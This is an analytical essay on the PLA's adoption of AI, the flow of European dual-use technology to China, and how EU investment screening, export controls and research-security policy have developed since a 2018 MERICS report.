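Wang and colleagues looked for cases of the PLA actually using AI and found them mostly behind the front line. Units in several regions reported using AI to manage supplies, and there were many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found only concepts for the two central promises of intelligentized warfare, faster decisions in combat and unmanned systems that cooperate. Their search covered open publications up to July 2025, so they would have missed a secret or more recent system. But the PLA likes to publicise its successes, so the lack of reports is some evidence that it wasn't yet using AI in these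 two ways.

Two months later, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft at a parade in Beijing. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay by CSET researchers that QOSHE reposted from Foreign Affairs, cites the parade and purchasing documents and concludes that the PLA "is delivering". But its examples are swarms and robots under development, and the parade doesn't show whether the vehicles can navigate under jamming or tell friend from enemy.

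State media also used the word "intelligent" loosely. Wang and colleagues note that before the parade, People's Daily named three signs of intelligentization: the unmanned weapons, the use of simulation to rehearse the parade, and the use of AI to register and monitor the equipment.

The official language of 2026 is also cautious. On 30 July Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). In October PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("military rules before algorithms", 2026) described intelligentized war as only beginning to take shape, seven years after the white paper said it was on the horizon. It argued that a technical lead does not turn into fighting power by itself, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when combined with new organisation, tactics and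 command.

### The officers and the purges

AI appeals to the PLA partly because it might make up for weak personnel. In 2018, Nouwens and Legarda described unmanned systems as a temporary workaround for the low combat readiness of Chinese troops. The PLA calls its officers' shortcomings the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation, to understand orders from above and to handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA's lack of trust in its officers makes decision-support software especially attractive to it.

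Such software needs users who can ask it the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and take responsibility for the result. An officer who can't judge a situation alone will struggle to notice when the software gets it wrong. PLA authors worry about invented answers and about "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the system selects for them.

Xi's purges of the high command probably make this worse. In 2025, another unsigned part of the tracker by Legarda and Drinhausen noted that senior officers kept disappearing or being disgraced, and that the campaign was likely to spread fear down the ranks. One of the purged officers was Li Shangfu. Nouwens and Legarda mention in their 2018 report that he moved from the Strategic Support Force in 2017 to head the PLA's equipment department, which some analysts took as a sign that new technology was entering procurement. Li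 became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post that October, and the party expelled him in 2024 for bribery. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, who had run the equipment department before Li.

The effect on AI is uncertain. Removing corrupt buyers could improve procurement in the long run. In the meantime, frightened officers have good reason to avoid risky projects and to follow a machine's recommendation, which they can blame if something goes wrong. Mayer suggests that the leadership may also use AI to watch operations in detail and tighten central control, which would give junior commanders even less practice making their own decisions.

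### The questions of 2018

By late 2026 some of the questions that Nouwens and Legarda left for their readers have answers.

Beidou met its target when China declared the worldwide service open in July 2020, a month after the final launch. Most new phones use both Beidou and GPS, so it matters less than it seemed to whether Beidou will replace GPS in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program.

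Neither China nor the United States has publicly demonstrated a quantum radar that reliably detects stealth aircraft. The two quantum-related requests that Probasco and colleagues describe were for testing encryption and quantum software.

Another question was whether autonomous vehicles would join military exercises, for example to carry supplies. In May 2024 Chinese troops brought robot dogs with rifles to an exercise in Cambodia, but soldiers controlled them remotely. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports heavy PLA investment in AI-enabled unmanned systems and swarming. Driverless supply trucks seem further off. Wang and colleagues discuss them as something the PLA could adapt from commercial vehicles.

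Nouwens and Legarda also asked whether underwater drones would help China defend its claims in the East and South China Seas. According to the QOSHE essay, the PLA is experimenting with several kinds and has placed sensors in the oceans to track submarines. That is a step towards using drones this way, but it does not show that they already patrol disputed waters.

Nouwens and Legarda wondered whether China would explain how the Strategic Support Force and the Ministry of State Security divided cyber work between them. Xi dissolved the force, which appears throughout their chapter, in April 2024, little more than eight years after creating it. Its space and cyber branches became separate forces, and a new Information Support Force took over the networks that connect the PLA. Intelligentized warfare would depend on those networks, so the change suggests that the PLA was still working on the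 second stage of its modernisation while it promoted the third.

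## What Europe stands to lose and what it should do

In 2018 European companies still led their Chinese rivals in some fields, especially robotics, cyber security and the production of high-tech components. Nouwens and Legarda argue that China had therefore come to see Europe as something like a "technology piggybank", a place to get what its own industry lacked. They cite no Chinese source for the phrase, and it makes the transfer of technology sound more deliberate than their cases do. Europeans entered most of the deals willingly, and only one of the six cases below was theft.

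### How European technology reached China

The best evidence of military use concerns ship engines, the least modern technology of the six. S.E.M.T. Pielstick, a French subsidiary of the German company MAN Diesel & Turbo, supplied the type of engine that powers the PLA Navy's Jiangkai I and II frigates. Chinese factories also build civilian marine diesels under licence from another German company, MTU Friedrichshafen, and the navy reportedly uses them in its Song-class submarines. Marine diesels can power both civilian and military vessels, and Nouwens and Legarda describe no breach of export law in either case.

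The takeovers were legal too. In 2008 a Chinese maker of railway equipment bought Dynex, a British company that produces semiconductors for very high power. These reportedly became fundamental to China's work on electromagnetic catapults, which launch aircraft from a carrier. China's first carrier with such catapults, the *Fujian*, entered service in November 2025, but how much Dynex's technology contributed to them is uncertain. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, Germany's best-known robotics company. Nouwens and Legarda offer no evidence that the PLA gained anything from the sale, which mattered more because it led the German government to tighten its takeover rules. In August 2018 the government moved to stop a Chinese group from buying Leifeld Metal Spinning, whose machines shape metal for the aerospace industry.

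In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with hacking Siemens and two other companies. Nouwens and Legarda report a rumour that the hackers wanted Siemens's research into guidance and navigation, which would have military uses. But the prosecutors linked navigation technology to another victim, the American company Trimble, and said the data stolen from Siemens concerned its energy, technology and transport businesses. There is therefore fairly strong evidence of theft from Siemens but only weak evidence of a military purpose.

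One example of joint research is Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which China joined as a partner in 2003, contributing €200 million. The EU excluded China in 2007, but by then China had seen information with military uses and reportedly built some of it into its own system, Beidou. The PLA certainly uses Beidou, and the only doubt is how much Europe contributed to it.

The 2016 quantum satellite is a different sort of loss. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first took the idea to the European Space Agency, which was too slow to decide. He then worked with a Chinese team under Pan Jianwei, his former doctoral student. Nouwens and Legarda call this a "clear case" of cooperation that produced systems the PLA went on to use. Their own caution about military uses of quantum technology contradicts this claim and is better founded. China also did not take anything that Europe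 had been willing to fund.

Most of these transfers were lawful, so better enforcement would not have stopped them. European governments would have had to change their rules or spend more money themselves, and Nouwens and Legarda recommend both.

### Protecting technology: the advice of 2018 and what followed

Investment screening lets governments review foreign purchases of companies and block them on security grounds. Only 12 EU countries had it in 2018. The EU was finalising a common framework, but member states would be free to ignore the European Commission's findings. Nouwens and Legarda called this "deeply problematic". If a stricter system proved impossible for the whole EU, they wanted a group of willing countries to start one and attract others with research funding.

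The EU has since done much of this. By early 2026, 26 of the 27 members had screening laws and Cyprus was about to follow, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. In June the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) made screening compulsory. It also covers purchases that foreign companies make through EU subsidiaries, which the earlier rules missed. Every country must now screen at least a minimum range of fields, which includes dual-use goods and critical technologies, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), and AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*.

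Two limits remain. The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but its rules apply only from 17 January 2028 (Wolters Kluwer, *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*, 2026). And although the review is binding, the EU's opinion is only advisory, so each government still makes the final decision alone. A country that wants a Chinese investor's money can approve a sale that alarms its neighbours, although it will have to answer to them and to the Commission more fully than before.

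Nouwens and Legarda criticised the EU's export controls mainly because national governments interpreted the rules differently, the list of controlled goods lagged behind technology, and member states reported only the licences they refused. They wanted stricter controls, public action to block worrying exports, and a definition of "dual-use" shared with countries such as the United States and Australia. They also mistakenly write that the EU's 1998 code on arms exports predates the Maastricht Treaty, which leaders signed in 1992. They may have had in mind the arms embargo that European leaders declared against China in 1989.

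A new EU regulation in 2021 dealt with the third complaint by requiring yearly figures on licences granted as well as refused. In 2025 the Commission updated the control list, adding quantum computers and more equipment for making chips. National authorities still issue the licences, however, and the best-known European restriction on China came from the Netherlands alone. In 2023, under American pressure, the Dutch government began requiring licences for exports of some advanced chip-making machines.

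For cyber defence, the advice was to improve training and resilience, work more closely with companies, and find out which Chinese bodies were behind the attacks on Europe. In 2020 the EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, including on two Chinese citizens and a Chinese company. A 2022 directive requires firms in critical sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. It is hard to tell whether Chinese hackers steal less as a result, for the same reason that Nouwens and Legarda found China's abilities hard to judge.

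They wanted research cooperation to continue and foreign students to keep their access to European universities. But they asked the EU to decide which fields were too sensitive to share, and to insist on clear agreements about data and patents. Altynay Junusova and Antonia Hmaidi report in MERICS's comment on Europe's research dilemma that in February 2026 the Commission excluded Chinese organisations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program. Horizon Europe has about €94 billion for seven years, whereas national research budgets came to €128 billion in 2024 alone. The EU's 2024 recommendations on research security were meant to cover that national funding too, but most governments have not turned them into binding rules. The Dutch have set up a national contact point for universities, while Germany has done little.

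### Promoting it

Nouwens and Legarda also wanted the EU to assess what technology its economies and armed forces would need, and then draw up a common plan. The closest the EU has come so far is a protective measure from 2023, when the Commission listed critical technologies, including AI, and recommended that member states jointly assess the risk of leakage, as Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Entanglements*. Such an assessment can identify what Europe might lose, but not what governments should build.

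They complained that no EU fund was specifically for dual-use technology and that funding applications often took too long. They suggested tax breaks and large government-led projects, with the Apollo program as one model. The European Defence Fund, one of the funds they considered inadequate, has since received about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. But the EU reserved it for military projects and Horizon Europe for civilian research, which preserved the division that a dual-use fund was supposed to bridge. EuroHub4Sino's *China's PLA and Europe's Supply Chain Trap* (2026) blames high costs and political fragmentation for slow progress on screening and on the EU's program to make more of its own chips.

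On education, Nouwens and Legarda proposed more technical teaching from secondary school onwards, apprenticeships, and an exchange scheme between research centres. This advice is the hardest to check because they set no targets. Member states run their own schools and universities, so the EU could do only part of it.

### Why they reject both imitation and separation

Nouwens and Legarda think copying China would not work because the EU and its members divide responsibility for industry, research and defence in complicated ways. No European body could give orders to all three as the Communist Party does. Nouwens and Legarda would rather Europe build on what it has, such as skilled engineers and inventive private companies, and on joint ventures like Airbus. The mixed record of military-civil fusion is another reason not to copy China, though they don't make that argument.

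Nouwens and Legarda also oppose ending cooperation, since they think Europe and China could help each other on climate change, ageing and space exploration. Space is an odd example after Galileo. Junusova and Hmaidi show that even climate research has become difficult, because satellites that measure emissions and observe thawing permafrost can also track ships and vehicles. They see clear evidence that the PLA uses data from China's civilian satellites. A list of forbidden fields, as Nouwens and Legarda proposed, would either let such projects through or ban most climate research done by satellite. Junusova and Hmaidi prefer to check each project's technology and partners, which is slower and more expensive but fits the problem better.

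### Legarda's chapter on geopolitical competition

Legarda placed technology within a wider rivalry in her chapter of *Towards a "Principles First Approach" in Europe's China Policy*, a MERICS volume edited by Huotari, Weidenfeld and Wessling (2020). She argued that European governments had put trade first and hoped that China would gradually adopt Western norms, while Beijing had grown confident in its own strength and saw openings wherever Western influence was fading. Europe would therefore have to resist China in some places but could still work with it in others.

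The choice depends on how much power the EU has in a region and how far China's conduct there conflicts with the norms of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Legarda goes through four regions:

- In the Western Balkans, Europe is the largest investor and most countries want to join the EU. It should contain China there by making membership a more credible prospect and helping governments examine Chinese loans before they accept them.
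- In the Middle East and North Africa, Europe has less power. It can cooperate against piracy but should oppose Chinese exports of restricted weapons and surveillance technology.
- In the Indo-Pacific, it has little power, and should object publicly and work with partners such as Japan, India and Australia.
- In the Arctic, it is militarily weak, but three EU members are Arctic states and can help to keep China from shaping the region's rules.

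Legarda's advice becomes less substantial as Europe's power declines. For the Indo-Pacific, it amounts to little more than protesting alongside other countries, though that may be realistic. The volume's measure of power also counts dependence on China as a weakness, which connects the chapter to the 2018 report. A Europe that relied less on Chinese money and components would have more freedom to follow Legarda's advice. She notes that many governments avoided political disputes with Beijing for fear of retaliation.

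### Between Washington and Beijing

De-risking is the EU's policy of reducing risky dependence on China without ending trade. MERICS's recent risk trackers are largely about why this is so difficult, and one reason is the United States. In an unsigned section of the 2025 issue, which opened with Legarda and Drinhausen's article, MERICS wrote that President Trump's tariffs and his approach to Russia had weakened European trust in Washington. MERICS thought Europe was very unlikely to turn fully towards China. It was more worried that some European governments would renew economic ties with China to soften the effect of American tariffs, which would divide the EU and undermine de-risking.

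By the end of 2025 the concern was that the United States and China would settle matters without Europe. MERICS's *Top China Risks 2026*, also unsigned, draws on two closed workshops with European officials and experts. The EU gets almost all its rare earths, metals that the car and defence industries need, from China. When Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea in October 2025, Europe benefited from the pause in China's export controls on these metals but had no say in the talks.

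The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how this dependence limits Europe's ability to protect its technology. In October 2025, the Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of the company, amid allegations that its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had improperly transferred money and intellectual property. Shipments from Nexperia's factories in China then stopped. The German car-parts maker Bosch had to cut production at three plants, and the Dutch government later suspended its order. Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia was the kind of acquisition that worried Nouwens and Legarda, and it had also given China a way to retaliate.

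MERICS's June 2026 tracker lists Legarda as one of five authors. In its only signed article, Aurelio Insisa warns that Trump's remarks about Taiwan after his May summit with Xi could confuse European opinion and make Europe's quiet security work with the island harder to sustain. The unsigned part calls the calmer relations between Washington and Beijing good news for Europe, but warns that the EU could relax and let de-risking slow. It concludes that Europe "stands alone in its approach to China".

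European language on China has hardened in the meantime. In 2026 the Council of the EU for the first time called China a "key enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine and a critical long-term strategic challenge, according to CHOICE's *The Evolution of the EU and NATO Discourse on China* (2026). The wording is close to NATO's but commits no government to a particular measure.

### AI research with partners linked to the PLA

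The best figures on what Europe shares with China in AI come from a MERICS study by Arcesati and colleagues, which Legarda did not co-write. They searched an open database for English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author in China and one in Europe, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. They found 36,951 papers, and in 16,386 of them (44%) a Chinese partner belonged to the military or had close ties to it.

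That share covers very different partners. Most of the papers involve nominally civilian universities, such as Beihang (1,981 papers) and the Harbin Institute of Technology (1,941), which train engineers and do research for the defence industry. The PLA's own National University of Defense Technology accounts for 1,081 papers, about 3% of all the joint work, and other PLA institutions add a few hundred at most. The partners that Arcesati and colleagues list add up to about 14,000 papers, even if no paper counts twice. That is well short of the total, so the full set must include partners they don't list.

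A paper written with Harbin may be about medicine or the environment, and Arcesati and colleagues found many like that, but they also found some that are hard to defend. In 2022, for example, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich published a study with colleagues from a PLA university on using machine learning to extract data from satellite images, a step towards automated targeting. Arcesati and colleagues do not establish that the PLA used any of the results, but they do show that many European researchers were working with institutions whose job includes helping the PLA.

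EU rules would cover only part of this research, because British institutions took part in 47% of the joint papers. EU funding also gives Brussels limited influence, since about 80% of the papers that named their funders had Chinese funding.

### The costs of restriction and the strength of Europe's position

Britain would also lose the most from a break. In 2021, 21% of its AI papers had a Chinese co-author, while British partners contributed to only about 3% of China's English-language AI papers. Joint papers attract more citations than purely European ones, and China leads in some areas, including computer vision. Restrictions might not keep much from the PLA, since anyone can read a published paper. Arcesati and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that people also pass on knowledge while they work together. They would stop the riskiest partnerships and let the rest continue. They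 describe a mathematician working on target recognition who was about to invite a Chinese researcher who studied killer drones, but dropped the plan after receiving security advice.

The economic objection is that Europe can't afford a confrontation. *Distant Water Cannot Quench a Nearby Fire* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, defends Germany's hesitation as rational because its economy depends on exports and cheap inputs, and nobody has offered German companies a credible alternative. Business surveys support the point about companies. In one cited in MERICS's June tracker, 75% of European firms in China said production there was more efficient than in the rest of the world. MERICS replies that what is rational for each company hurts Europe as a whole, because every new factory in China makes Chinese industry more competitive and takes orders away from European suppliers.

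Steven Everts, who directs the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), thinks waiting will only leave Europe worse off. In June 2026 Everts (2026) called for tariffs in vulnerable sectors and a preference for European goods in public purchasing, even at the risk of Chinese retaliation. By October he was writing that Germany now wanted a tougher line. In EUISS's *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (2026), he argues that Europe "holds better cards than it thinks" because China is weaker than it admits. Official growth was 4.5%, but analysts in China privately put it below 3%, and people in finance told his team that about one loan in five was not being repaid.

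These are private estimates from one visit, and a weaker China would not necessarily be easier to deal with. MERICS reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and expects the same troubles to make Beijing less willing to compromise. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations takes a more modest view in Kyiv Post's *Europe Must Move Beyond 'De-Risking' to Build Credible Economic Deterrence*. He says Europe has no single chokepoint like those of China and the United States, and should combine many smaller forms of pressure. Access to its market is probably the most useful of these, because Chinese factories produce far more than Chinese consumers buy and need European customers now that tariffs limit their sales to the United States.
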